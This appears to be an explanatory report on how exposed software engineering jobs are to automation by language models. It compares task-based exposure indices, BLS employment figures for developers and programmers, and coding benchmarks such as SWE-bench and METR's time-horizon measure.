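# How exposed software engineering is to automation by language models, and what task-level estimates measure

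## Jobs, tasks and the meaning of exposure

Software engineering is the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do a good deal of this work, and coding tools built on them were on the market before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Economists who study the effects of AI on employment therefore tend to look at programmers first. Crane and Soto (2026) reason in *AI and Coder Employment*, a US Federal Reserve study, that if these systems are going to change the job market much, the change should show up among programmers before anywhere else.

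Researchers have since published many percentages for software engineering. Some come from people or models rating lists of tasks, some from logs of what users ask a chatbot to do, and some from experiments on working programmers. A figure such as "70% exposed" usually measures something much narrower than the share of jobs about to disappear.

### Why economists count tasks

Current thinking about machines and jobs owes a lot to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, a 2003 article by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They argued that computers follow explicit rules, so they can replace people in routine work, which can be written down as a procedure, such as posting entries in a ledger. In work whose rules nobody could state, such as persuading a client or solving an unfamiliar problem, computers helped people rather than replacing them. Most occupations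 contain both kinds of work. A computer takes over part of a secretary's day and leaves the rest, and what happens to secretaries depends on the mix. This is why jobs are often described as bundles of tasks.

Judging whole occupations without looking at their tasks causes problems. For a well-known 2017 estimate of automation risk by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, machine-learning experts judged each occupation as automatable or not. *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the ILO, the UN's labour agency, finds two faults in the estimate: occupations with enough automatable tasks were often rated high risk in their entirety, and the experts wrongly assumed that most creative and non-routine mental work would stay out of reach. The 2003 distinction between routine and non-routine work has a similar problem. It classed programming as non-routine, and so hard to automate, but language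 models now write programs. But treating a job as a bundle of tasks doesn't depend on where that line is drawn, and economists still do it.

Measuring an occupation's exposure requires a list of its tasks. Most studies take theirs from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that covers roughly 1,000 occupations and about 18,800 occupation-task pairs. It also lists the skills, abilities, knowledge and broader work activities that each occupation requires. Skills are rated for importance on a scale of 1 to 5, based on surveys of people in the job and ratings by occupational analysts. Tasks have importance weights too, which researchers typically use to combine task exposure scores into one number for the occupation.

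The weights measure how essential a task is, not how many hours it takes. The descriptions are of American jobs, and the ILO notes that people with the same job title can do different work in another country. Adding up the scores also treats the tasks as independent, but fast code is of little use to a developer who hasn't settled what the customer wants.

### From a task to a job

A task that a model could do and a job that disappears are several steps apart. The steps run like this:

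1. A language model could do the task, or speed it up.
2. People do use a model for it.
3. Using it saves them time.
4. The time saved turns into more finished software.
5. The extra software, or its lower cost, changes how many people work in the occupation.

An occupation can score high on exposure while its output and employment stay the same. Suppose an insurance company has ten developers, whose work consists of ten tasks that count equally toward an exposure score. Raters decide that a model could speed up eight of the tasks, so the developers score 80%. The company's lawyers allow a model for only two, writing code and writing tests. Those two tasks took twelve hours of each developer's forty-hour week, and with the model they take eight. This saves the team forty hours a week, equivalent to one full-time developer. But a single auditor must approve every change before release, and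 she can review only six a week, which is how many the team was already producing. The company therefore still releases six changes a week and employs ten developers.

The audit is a bottleneck, a step that limits total output however fast the other steps become. With a second auditor, the team could release about twenty changes every three weeks, up from eighteen. Depending on customer demand, the company might then hire an eleventh developer to release still more, or let one go because nine can now produce the old six a week.

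*Exposure* is the degree to which language models could speed up an occupation's tasks, or to which people already use them for those tasks. Raters estimate theoretical exposure by reading task descriptions and judging what a model could do (the insurer's 80%). Researchers measure observed exposure by matching records of people's requests to an AI product with O*NET tasks. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined three measures of theoretical exposure with two of observed exposure and sorted 831 occupations into four groups, from low to very high. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains that the categories do not forecast employment or wages, or estimate the probability of adoption, productivity or the number of workers replaced. The categories are also relative, so some occupations would rank as very highly exposed even if models could do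 very little of anyone's work. The three theoretical measures assume models no better than those of mid-2023, so that part of the ranking is already out of date.

Agencies define exposure differently. The ILO brief describes it as the extent to which AI can substitute for people in particular tasks, while BLS also counts tasks in which AI could only assist. If people in an occupation do much of their work faster with a model but never hand that work over to it, the occupation is exposed under the BLS definition and hardly exposed under the ILO's.

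*Adoption* means that people in the occupation, or the firms that employ them, have started using the tool for their work. Observed exposure differs from adoption because it is based on records of requests, which may come from people in any job. A florist who asks a chatbot to repair her shop's website adds a little to the observed exposure of web developers. BLS cautions that its usage measures do not directly observe whether workers in a given occupation used AI on the job.

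In *automating use*, a developer hands a task to the model, for example by giving a bug report to a coding agent and getting back a finished repair. In *assisting use*, the developer works on the task with the model, for example by accepting or rejecting its suggestions while typing. The BLS categories don't separate the two.

*Displacement* is the loss of jobs or hours because a machine does the work. Both assisting and automating use can cause it, though neither always does. Crane and Soto first consider an assisting tool that lets each programmer finish sooner. If customers want only so much software, fewer programmers can supply it and employment falls. If cheaper code opens up a much larger market, employment can rise, which they think is more likely in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products. Handing over whole tasks can also have either result. The insurer's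 developers handed over forty hours of work a week, and the company displaced nobody. Jobs can also be lost when no time is saved, because an employer who expects gains may stop hiring early. Crane and Soto leave open how much of this has happened.

### Software developers and computer programmers

People who make software are divided in US statistics into several occupations, including software developers and computer programmers, names that most readers would take for synonyms. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, software developers work out what users need, design a program and plan how its pieces fit together. Computer programmers turn those designs into instructions that a computer can follow, though the duties overlap in some businesses.

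There are far more developers than programmers. BLS's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* puts developers at 1,717,800 jobs in 2025. BLS's *Computer Programmers* gave 139,400 programmer jobs in 2023. Wagedex's *Computer Programmers Salary* reproduces figures from the bureau's May 2025 employer survey, which found 92,230. That survey leaves out the self-employed, who were 11% of programmers in 2023, so the true drop is somewhat smaller than the difference between the two programmer figures.

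The BLS household survey gives quite different totals. *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* lists 389,000 computer programmers in the labour force, about four times the employers' count, and 2,330,000 software developers. Respondents describe their job title and usual duties, and analysts then choose the occupation. If someone answers "programmer", their employer may well report them as a developer. Crane and Soto suspect that such errors explain part of the difference.

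| | Software developers | Computer programmers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, 2022 | 1,594,500 | 147,400 | BLS |
| Jobs, 2025 | 1,717,800 | 92,230 (employees only) | BLS; Wagedex |
| Labour force, household survey, 2025 | 2,330,000 | 389,000 | BLS |

For 2024 to 2034, BLS projected 16% growth in developer jobs, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, and a 6% decline in programmer jobs. Its newer projection for developers is 10% growth from 2025 to 2035. BLS expects that growth to add 174,700 developer jobs, nearly twice the number of programmers that employers reported in 2025.

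A true statement about computer programmers can badly mislead about software developers. The number of full-time programmers in the household survey fell from 422,000 in 2022 to 325,000 in 2024, according to *Employed full time*, a series on FRED, the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. A headline reading "programming jobs down by almost a quarter since ChatGPT" would have been accurate, but over the same two years BLS's count of software developers rose by about 6%. The programmer series is also volatile, and rose again to 352,000 in 2025. Its decline began long before ChatGPT, with the count falling from 689,000 in 2000 to 492,000 in 2003. Roughly four-fifths of the fall between 2000 and 2025 had happened by 2022, and language models can hardly account for that part. Besides automation, BLS attributes the decline to developers increasingly doing the more skilled programming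 themselves, which means some of the work has moved to developers rather than disappeared.

The opposite mistake is to cite the growth in the number of developers as proof that people who mostly write code are safe. Some studies avoid choosing between developers and programmers by combining them in a wider group. Crane and Soto track the employment of "coders", who make up about 3.7% of American workers and include developers, programmers and web developers, but also network administrators, statistical assistants and a few physicists.

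### A task list with little code in it

O*NET OnLine lists seventeen tasks for software developers. Three involve code: modifying existing software to correct errors or improve performance; designing, developing and modifying software systems; and developing or directing testing, "programming, or documentation". None consists only of writing a program. Many of the others involve conferring with colleagues, managers and customers, preparing reports, setting performance standards, coordinating installation and training users. Two nearly identical tasks cover supervising programmers and other technical staff. According to the BLS handbook, too, writing code is not a developer's primary responsibility.

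Crane and Soto ran into the problem while deciding who counts as a coder. They wanted to use O*NET's rating of how important programming is to an occupation, but found none for software developers, so they trained a statistical model to predict the rating from the wording of an occupation's tasks. The model worked well on occupations with known ratings (a rank correlation of about 0.9). It gave software developers 2.28 out of 5, slightly above computer user support specialists (help-desk staff) and far below computer programmers, who have 4.75. Their cut-off was 2.76, so the rule would have excluded software developers, the largest occupation in their group, with more than a third of its workers.

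Crane and Soto turned to a different source, the job duties that people had described in their own words for a 2018 Census Bureau survey. Developers' answers included "write code", "coding" and many variations on "develop software". Crane and Soto chose not to count that last phrase as programming, but 28% of the 101 developers' answers still qualified, compared with 73% of the 22 programmers' answers. They then overrode the prediction and set the developers' rating to 4 by hand. That rating is a judgement based on about a hundred old survey answers, but leaving developers out of a study of coders would have been much odder. O*NET now lists Programming among developers' skills, though its task list for the occupation still doesn't include it.

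The choice of tasks listed for an occupation affects every exposure score that researchers build from them. Three of the seventeen tasks listed for software developers are related to code. If all seventeen count equally, models that could do those three perfectly and nothing else would give developers a score of 18%. Models that could do the other fourteen, including reports, meetings and requirements, but could not program at all would give a score of 82%. Weighting tasks by importance changes these numbers somewhat, but it cannot account for tasks missing from the list. A high theoretical score for developers may therefore reflect models' ability to handle correspondence more than their ability to code, and a better coding model may barely change the score.

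Observed exposure has a related problem. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has its model match each user's request to the O*NET task that fits best. The task list for software developers has no exact match for a request to write a new function, but writing programs is the core of the computer programmer's job. The request can easily be counted under programmers, and the work of 1.7 million developers then inflates the apparent exposure of about 90,000 programmers.

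## Ratings of which programming tasks a model could speed up

Most theoretical exposure scores for programmers are based on one test from 2023. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had raters judge whether a language model could halve the time needed for each task in O*NET. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The ratings are old for this field, but BLS still based its August 2026 exposure categories partly on them. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, note that employment studies in 2026 also rely on them, partly because the original study wasn't designed to be repeated.

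### The halving test

Under the 2023 test, a task is exposed if a model, or software built around one, would let a person finish it in half the time or less at the same quality. Quality counts as the same if whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. The raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful model, which could take in about 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about the past year unless the worker supplied it. They then put each task into one of four classes:

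- **E0, no exposure.** The model saves less than half the time, or the work gets worse. Tasks that depend heavily on dealing with people in person also belong here.
- **E1, direct exposure.** The model halves the time by itself, through an ordinary chat window. Writing code from complex instructions and editing code to a specification are among the rubric's examples.
- **E2, exposure through added software.** The model alone isn't enough, but a rater can easily imagine software built on it that would halve the time, for instance by searching a company's own documents.
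- **E3, exposure through images.** The time halves if the model can also read and produce pictures.

Writing a short function from a written description is E1. Finding out why last night's payroll run failed is more likely E2, because the model would first need access to the company's logs.

Eloundou and colleagues say the threshold of one half is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could interpret it easily, and set it fairly high because they guessed that time savings in real workplaces would be smaller than the ratings suggested. Under this threshold, a tool that cuts the time a task takes by 45% does not count, and one that cuts it by 95% counts the same as one that cuts it by 50%.

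Because E2 depends on software that may not exist, Eloundou and colleagues calculated three scores for each occupation:

- low score: α = E1
- middle score: β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- high score: ζ = E1 + E2

E1 and E2 stand for the shares of the occupation's tasks in each class, and E2 includes the E3 tasks. Most of the published averages give tasks that O*NET marks as "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. For the average occupation, the human ratings give 0.14, 0.30 or 0.46, depending on the score. Eloundou and colleagues use the middle score by default. Its weight of one half for E2 is a convention, meant to allow for the extra investment that E2 software would take.

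### People and GPT-4 as raters

The human raters were Eloundou and colleagues, plus contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew the models well but weren't drawn from a wide range of occupations. They mostly rated O*NET's "detailed work activities", general descriptions that several occupations can share, without knowing which occupation they were rating. One such activity, carrying out sales and other financial transactions, covers both casino cashiers, who deal with customers in person, and online merchants, who do everything at a computer. Separately, an early version of GPT-4 classified all 19,265 pairs of task and occupation.

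People and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks about whether a model alone would halve the time (E1). Each gave only about 15% of tasks that label, so if both had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would still have agreed about 75% of the time, mostly on "no". The correlation between their answers was just 0.22. On whether a model *or* software built on it would halve the time, they agreed on 82.1% of tasks, where chance would give about 50%, and the correlation was 0.65. The raters therefore agreed fairly well on which tasks language models might affect, but poorly on which tasks a plain chatbot could already speed up. The low score is the only one of the three that doesn't depend on imagined software, and it's also the one on which the raters agreed least.

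The ratings also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Eloundou and colleagues gave GPT-4 a second, slightly different version of the rubric, the average middle score across 750 occupations fell from 0.33 to 0.26. They present the human ratings as their main results and treat neither the human nor the GPT-4 ratings as the truth. But later researchers often use the GPT-4 ratings, as Yu (2026) does in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a study of working conditions.

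Both the human raters and GPT-4 gave programming work high scores. In the human ratings, the low score is about 0.64 higher for occupations where programming matters most than for those where it matters least, holding other skills equal. For writing, the difference is 0.37. GPT-4 gave blockchain engineers a low score of 94.1% and a middle score of 97.1%, which is consistent with seventeen tasks, sixteen rated E1 and one rated E2. The human raters gave fifteen occupations a high score of 100%, including web and digital interface designers.

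Neither software developers nor computer programmers are among the top five occupations on the low or the middle score, whoever did the rating. For developers, the conferring and supervising tasks on their O*NET list probably lower the score. Animal scientists are in the human raters' top five on both scores, so it would be unwise to put much weight on any one occupation's rank. The rubric's examples may have raised computing scores. One example is a computer scientists' task, applying theoretical expertise to create new technology, which the rubric labels E1 on the grounds that a model can learn the theory in training. That label seems generous for 2023.

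### One developer, three scores

Take an invented developer with a forty-hour week and ten tasks, classed under the 2023 rubric:

| Task | Hours a week | Share of week | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write new code | 8 | 20% | E1 |
| Correct errors in existing code | 4 | 10% | E1 |
| Write tests | 4 | 10% | E1 |
| Write documentation | 2 | 5% | E1 |
| Trace faults through the system's logs | 6 | 15% | E2 |
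| Review colleagues' changes | 4 | 10% | E2 |
| Check changes against the company's security rules | 2 | 5% | E2 |
| Find out what customers need | 4 | 10% | E0 |
| Attend team meetings | 4 | 10% | E0 |
| Train new colleagues in person | 2 | 5% | E0 |

The three E2 tasks need far more than 2,000 words of private logs, code or rules. The E0 tasks depend on people talking to each other. Meetings are a borderline case, and Eloundou and colleagues found that raters tended to have trouble rating tasks where a model could help only if several people changed their habits.

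Tasks rated E1 take up 45% of the developer's week and tasks rated E2 take up 30%, so the low score is 0.45, the middle score is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, and the high score is 0.75. If each of the ten tasks counts equally, the scores fall to 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70, because the developer spends more time on writing code and tracing faults than on the average task. Weighting by O*NET's core and supplemental labels would give a third set of scores. Hours are the most useful weights for working out how much time a model saves, but researchers have to estimate them from survey answers about how often people do each task.

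### What a score of 0.6 guarantees

If every rating is correct, then under the rubric a model would save the developer at least half of the 18 hours she spends on E1 tasks, which is 9 hours, or 22.5% of her week. If someone builds the software needed for her E2 tasks, which take 12 hours, she would save at least another 6 hours, for a total of at least 15 hours, or 37.5%. The middle score of 0.60 therefore doesn't guarantee that 60% of her work would disappear.

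Other occupations with the same score could have quite different guaranteed time savings. Let *a* be the share of time in E1 and *b* the share in E2, so that *a* + *b*/2 = 0.6. Since the two shares can't add up to more than 1, *a* must be between 0.2 and 0.6. If *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0, so a model saves at least 30% of the week today and extra software adds nothing. If *a* is 0.2, *b* is 0.8, so a model saves at least 10% of the week today and at least 50% once the software exists. Workers in these two occupations would want very different advice about the next couple of years, even though the scores are the same.

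These figures are minimums, and the score puts no useful upper limit on the savings. A model might cut the time for an E1 task by 90%. It might cut the time for every task in another occupation by 40%. That occupation would score zero on all three measures, but its workers would save 16 hours of a 40-hour week, which is more than the minimum for our developer with or without the extra software.

The replacement reading has some support. When Eloundou and colleagues rated a sample of tasks themselves, they found that the halving test matched fairly closely whether a model could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. If the developer hands over her E1 tasks entirely, she has 18 fewer hours of work, or 45% of the week. If the software for E2 also exists and does those tasks entirely, her work falls by 75%. Neither case removes 60%, which is the average of the two. Eloundou and colleagues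 define exposure without distinguishing between technology that helps workers and technology that displaces them.

These sums also treat the tasks as independent. In practice, a colleague may take longer to check a change that a model wrote. If the developer's review work doubles from 4 hours to 8, the 9 hours saved shrink to 5. Eloundou and colleagues list this kind of dependence among their limitations, and accept that their analysis would largely be invalid if a list of tasks doesn't represent how people do most of the work in an occupation. That is a fair warning about occupation scores, but probably too harsh on their ratings of single tasks, which can be right even when the total is wrong.

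### Credit for software nobody had built

Some of the software that E2 tasks require has become available since 2023. The 2,000-word limit in the 2023 ratings allows only a few hundred lines of code, but coding agents now work across a company's whole codebase and run its tests. If the developer's employer has such an agent, and it halves the time for her three E2 tasks, they all move to E1. Her low, middle and high scores then all become 0.75, and she is guaranteed to save 15 hours, although her job hasn't changed. Anyone who uses the 2023 ratings today is assuming that she still works with the tools of 2023.

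To update the ratings, Mouchel and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had seven open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) rate all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in O*NET. They kept the halving test but changed the imagined tool to a 2026 chatbot that can browse the web, fill in forms and work in ordinary office software. Each model also received news and research passages about the task and facts about working conditions in the occupation. It had to split the task into two to five parts and base its label on the part that takes the most time.

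For programming, this update is still rather cautious. The new rubric gives searching a company's codebase or logs as an example of E2, on the view that an ordinary chatbot lacks access to them, although coding agents with that access are already on sale. Even so, one of the seven models put a central task of software developers, modifying existing software to correct errors or improve performance, in E1. Its written rationale was that coding takes most of the time and a model can speed it up substantially, though diagnosing complex errors might need deeper integration or human expertise. A rater who thought diagnosis took most of the time could easily have chosen E2 or E0, and O*NET has no data on which part takes longer.

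The GPT-4 ratings from 2023 put 41.4% of tasks in E2 or E3. The new models put only 12% to 24% there. They were not stingier about E1, and six of the seven placed more tasks in it than GPT-4's 13.5%. Most of the disagreement was therefore over tasks that would need extra software or the ability to handle images, and how much it matters depends on how much credit those tasks get. Mouchel and colleagues varied the credit from 0 to 1 and counted the American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5:

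| Credit for E2 and E3 tasks | 2023 GPT-4 ratings | Seven models, equal weights | Seven models, weighted to fit Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

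With no credit, the new ratings expose more workers than the old ones, but with full credit they expose far fewer. The old ratings are especially sensitive to the credit, and their count is more than thirteen times as high at full credit as at none. For example, the invented developer scores 0.45 with no credit and isn't counted as exposed, but a credit of 0.25 raises her score to 0.525, which is enough to count her. If all 1.7 million American software developers had her week, that change would add them all to the count.

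Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle how much credit to give, because it's a judgement about what an index is for. A government planning next year's retraining courses might reasonably choose a low credit, and one thinking about the next decade a high one. This seems right for software that doesn't exist yet, but it's less convincing for programming, where much of the missing software is now on sale. Researchers can test whether that software halves the time a given task takes.

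In the same study, the seven models put 69.0 million workers above 0.5, at the usual credit of one half, when they rated tasks without the passages, the working conditions and the instruction to split up each task. With all three, the figure was 39.0 million. Mouchel and colleagues changed the three together, so the comparison can't show which one caused the drop of 30 million. The models are also fairly small, so their ratings may be a poor guide to what the largest systems can do, and no independent people checked a random sample of the labels.

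Use of Anthropic's Claude provides one partial external check on the ratings. People bring Claude some of the tasks that the 2023 ratings class as exposed, but not others. When one task of each kind is compared, the 2023 ratings rank the used one higher about 54% of the time, with ties split evenly, compared with 50% by chance. The seven models' ratings do so 64% to 67% of the time, depending on the set-up. The 2023 ratings therefore barely help identify which exposed tasks people bring to a model, and the new ratings are somewhat better.

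### Other questions about the same jobs

Other ratings of occupations measure something different. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built an index from abilities rather than tasks. They asked people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, whether ten applications of AI related to the abilities that O*NET lists for occupations. Nobody rated programming itself, so a developer's score depends on abilities that the job shares with many others. The AI data behind the index date from 2020. Michael Webb compared the wording of patents with the wording of task descriptions, which measures what inventors were trying to patent. Those inventions may be years from reaching the market, or may never reach it.

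Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues built their index to study the value of companies. They kept the halving test and the half credit for tasks that need added software, but used an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to rate the tasks. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a 2026 working paper, looks five to ten years ahead. It compares what AI can do in nine cognitive, social and physical domains with what each occupation requires, and treats a small gap as high exposure. Current AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and is furthest from meeting those of jobs that need contextual judgement and responsibility. Software development involves a lot of both routine information processing and contextual judgement, so its place on such an index depends on how much of the job description covers settling requirements rather than writing code.

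Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, deal most directly with the confusion between speed-up and replacement. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label 18,797 tasks for each of 124 countries. A task counts as exposed only if current technology, including robots and ordinary software, could take over a meaningful part of its core, not merely help with it. For each exposed task, the model also labelled whether the technology would mainly replace labour, mainly make workers more productive, or could do either. The exposed share runs from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China, and in every country replacement alone is more common than assistance alone. Replacement is more common partly because the definition of exposure excludes light assistance.

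| Index | What it measures | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Whether ten AI applications relate to the abilities an occupation needs | Online survey respondents |
| Webb | Whether patents and task descriptions use similar words | Text matching |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Whether a model, perhaps with added software, would halve the time for a task | People and GPT-4 |
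| Eisfeldt and colleagues | The same | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| *The OECD AI exposure measure* | How far AI's abilities fall short of what an occupation needs | Indicators of AI capability |
| Garg and colleagues | Whether technology could take over part of a task's core, and whether it would replace or assist people | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Mouchel and colleagues | Whether a 2026 chatbot, perhaps with added software, would halve the time for a task | Seven open-weight models |

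The choice of exposure index can change a study's conclusion. Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with several earlier indices and found that Webb's measures for software and AI generally rose with theirs, while the index of Felten and his co-authors had little relation to theirs once they took the other measures into account. Yu found that occupations with more AI exposure tend to involve less dull, dirty or dangerous work, using either the Felten index or the 2023 GPT-4 ratings. After Yu adjusted for physical demands, required preparation and wages, the link remained with the Felten index but could be zero with the GPT-4 ratings.

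### Five sources, four categories

BLS based its exposure categories on three theoretical measures, the indices of Felten, Eloundou and Eisfeldt and their respective colleagues, and two measures of observed exposure, drawn from requests to Claude and to Microsoft's Copilot. Because the scales differ, BLS replaced each score with a percentile rank, the share of occupations that score lower on the same measure. Eloundou and colleagues publish six scores per occupation (low, middle and high, from people and from GPT-4), so BLS ranked all six and took the median. It estimated missing ranks for 75 of the 831 occupations. It then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two observed ranks, and ran a clustering algorithm on these two medians to sort occupations into the four categories.

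Three of the five merged measures depend on the 2023 halving test, so merging them doesn't fully average out that test's quirks. The theoretical result is the median of an occupation's Eloundou, Eisfeldt and Felten ranks. The Eloundou and Eisfeldt ratings came from the same question, and the median always stays between those two ranks, however the Felten survey's respondents answered about abilities. If an occupation ranks at 0.92 on the Eloundou measure and 0.88 on the Eisfeldt measure, a Felten rank of 0.10 gives a median of 0.88, and a Felten rank of 0.99 gives 0.92. Anthropic's measure of observed use also depends on the halving test, because it counts use of Claude for a task only if the task was rated in 2023 as one that a model could speed up. Only Microsoft's measure and the Felten index don't depend on the test.

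Software developers and data scientists are in the very high category, according to The News International's *High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (2026). Web developers are too, as the technology news site TechInformed reports, and so are customer service representatives. The category holds 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, so membership is little guide to how developers compare with the other 205.

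BLS warns that the categories should not be read as forecasts and that a low rating doesn't make an occupation safe from AI or other technology. It adds that ratings by language models depend on the model and prompt, that usage records may overrepresent early adopters, and that all five sources ignore bottlenecks and other links between parts of a job. Eloundou and colleagues had listed much the same weaknesses three years earlier, and combining sources that share them doesn't remove them.

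BLS projects that some occupations in the very high group will grow and others will shrink from 2025 to 2035, so the category is a weak guide to job growth. TechInformed reports projected growth of 35% for data scientists and nearly 4% for web developers, and a fall of 5%, or 141,800 jobs, for customer service representatives. Software developers are projected to gain 10%. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) gives growth of 7.3% for computer and mathematical occupations as a whole, against 3.5% for all jobs.

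These are forecasts, so they can't show that exposure is harmless. They aren't fully independent of the exposure scores, since BLS staff have used exposure estimates to decide which tasks and occupations to research first. BLS slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe the projection methods as designed for gradual rather than extremely rapid change. If coding agents alter developers' work within two or three years, the 10% projection could be far too high or far too low. The projections for developers and customer service representatives differ because of a judgement about demand. BLS expects more orders for AI systems, robotics and security software, but expects computers to handle more of the conversations that customer service staff have now.

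## Tests of models on programming work

A rater who judges that a model could halve the time needed for "modifying existing software to correct errors" is making an informed guess. Researchers can also give a model broken software and test whether it can repair it. Such tests, usually called benchmarks, are easier to build for programming than for most other work, because a computer can check the resulting code by running it.

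### Bug reports, freelance jobs and expert judges

The best-known programming benchmark is SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues at Princeton University published in October 2023. It contains 2,294 cases from 12 open-source Python projects, each a reported problem that a developer had fixed. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The patch is graded only by running the project's automated tests, and no person reviews it. Tests that the developer's fix turned from failing to passing must now pass, and tests that already passed must still pass.

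The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the cases in SWE-bench. By the end of 2025 the best scores were above 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 cases that developers hired by OpenAI had checked for fairness. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of these cases that a model had often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59% of them. Leading models could also recall parts of some original fixes, because the projects are public and the models had trained on them. For these reasons OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the subset and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had built from 1,865 harder problems in 41 projects, some of them private. When SWE-bench Pro launched in September 2025, the best models solved about 23% of its problems. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 80.3%, 21 points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to LeoDex's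 *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*.

A count of solved cases gives a one-line repair the same weight as a week's work. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from February 2025, weights jobs by price instead. It contains 1,488 jobs that Expensify, an expenses-software company, had offered to freelancers on the website Upwork. The pay ranged from $50 for a small repair to $32,000 for a new feature and totaled $1 million. About half the jobs require code, which OpenAI checked with programs that click through the finished app as a user would. In the other half, the model chooses among several freelancers' proposals and earns the money if it picks the one that the company's manager picked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, earned about $400,000 and solved roughly a quarter of the coding jobs in the public part of the set. By November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max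 solved about 80% of the coding jobs.

The Remote Labor Index has a stricter standard. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published it in October 2025. It contains 240 real freelance projects, worth more than $140,000 in total, each with the client's brief, the input files and the work a person delivered. Human judges compare the model's version with the person's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at the time passed on 2.5% of the projects. That result is more than a year old and predates the current generation of agents, so it is now mostly of historical interest. Much of the work was also animation, audio, architecture and graphic design, which programmers don't do.

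GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote based on their own work in 44 occupations, including software development. Other experts in the same occupation compared the model's result with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model (Claude Opus 4.1) won or tied 48% of the comparisons. GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026. Only 30 of the 1,320 tasks are for software developers, so the average is weak evidence of how models do on software work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), who were promoting a rival benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, make the reasonable objection that OpenAI shouldn't have chosen its fields by share of GDP and O*NET category, because AI's effects are so unevenly spread.

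A model's overall rank on benchmarks is a weak guide to its programming ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra scored three points below Fable.

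### Measuring difficulty in human time

A score of 80% on SWE-bench Pro is hard to relate to a developer's working week. METR, a research non-profit, measures tasks by how long they take people. Its March 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues, introduced the method. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Readers can easily mistake this for the time a model can work unattended, but a model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

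METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. It then runs each model about six times on each task, and an automatic scorer marks every run as a success or a failure. The January 2026 version of the suite had 228 tasks, such as writing a function to a specification or training a classifier.

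METR fits a curve to the results for each model:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes, so *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and β determines how much the odds fall each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 to 1, so the left side is zero and log₂ *t* = α/β. The 50% horizon is therefore 2^(α/β) minutes. For the 80% horizon, the odds are 4 to 1 and the exponent is (α − log 4)/β.

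Take an invented model that completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds fall from 4 to 1 to 1 to 4, a factor of 16, over four doublings of task length. On METR's curve they must fall by the same factor at each doubling, so they halve each time:

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
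| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The 50% horizon is two hours and the 80% horizon is half an hour (β is log 2, about 0.69, and α is about 4.79). If a second model had the same 50% horizon but its odds of success fell by a factor of four with each doubling of task length, its 80% horizon would be one hour. An employer who cares about reliability should therefore prefer the second model for short jobs.

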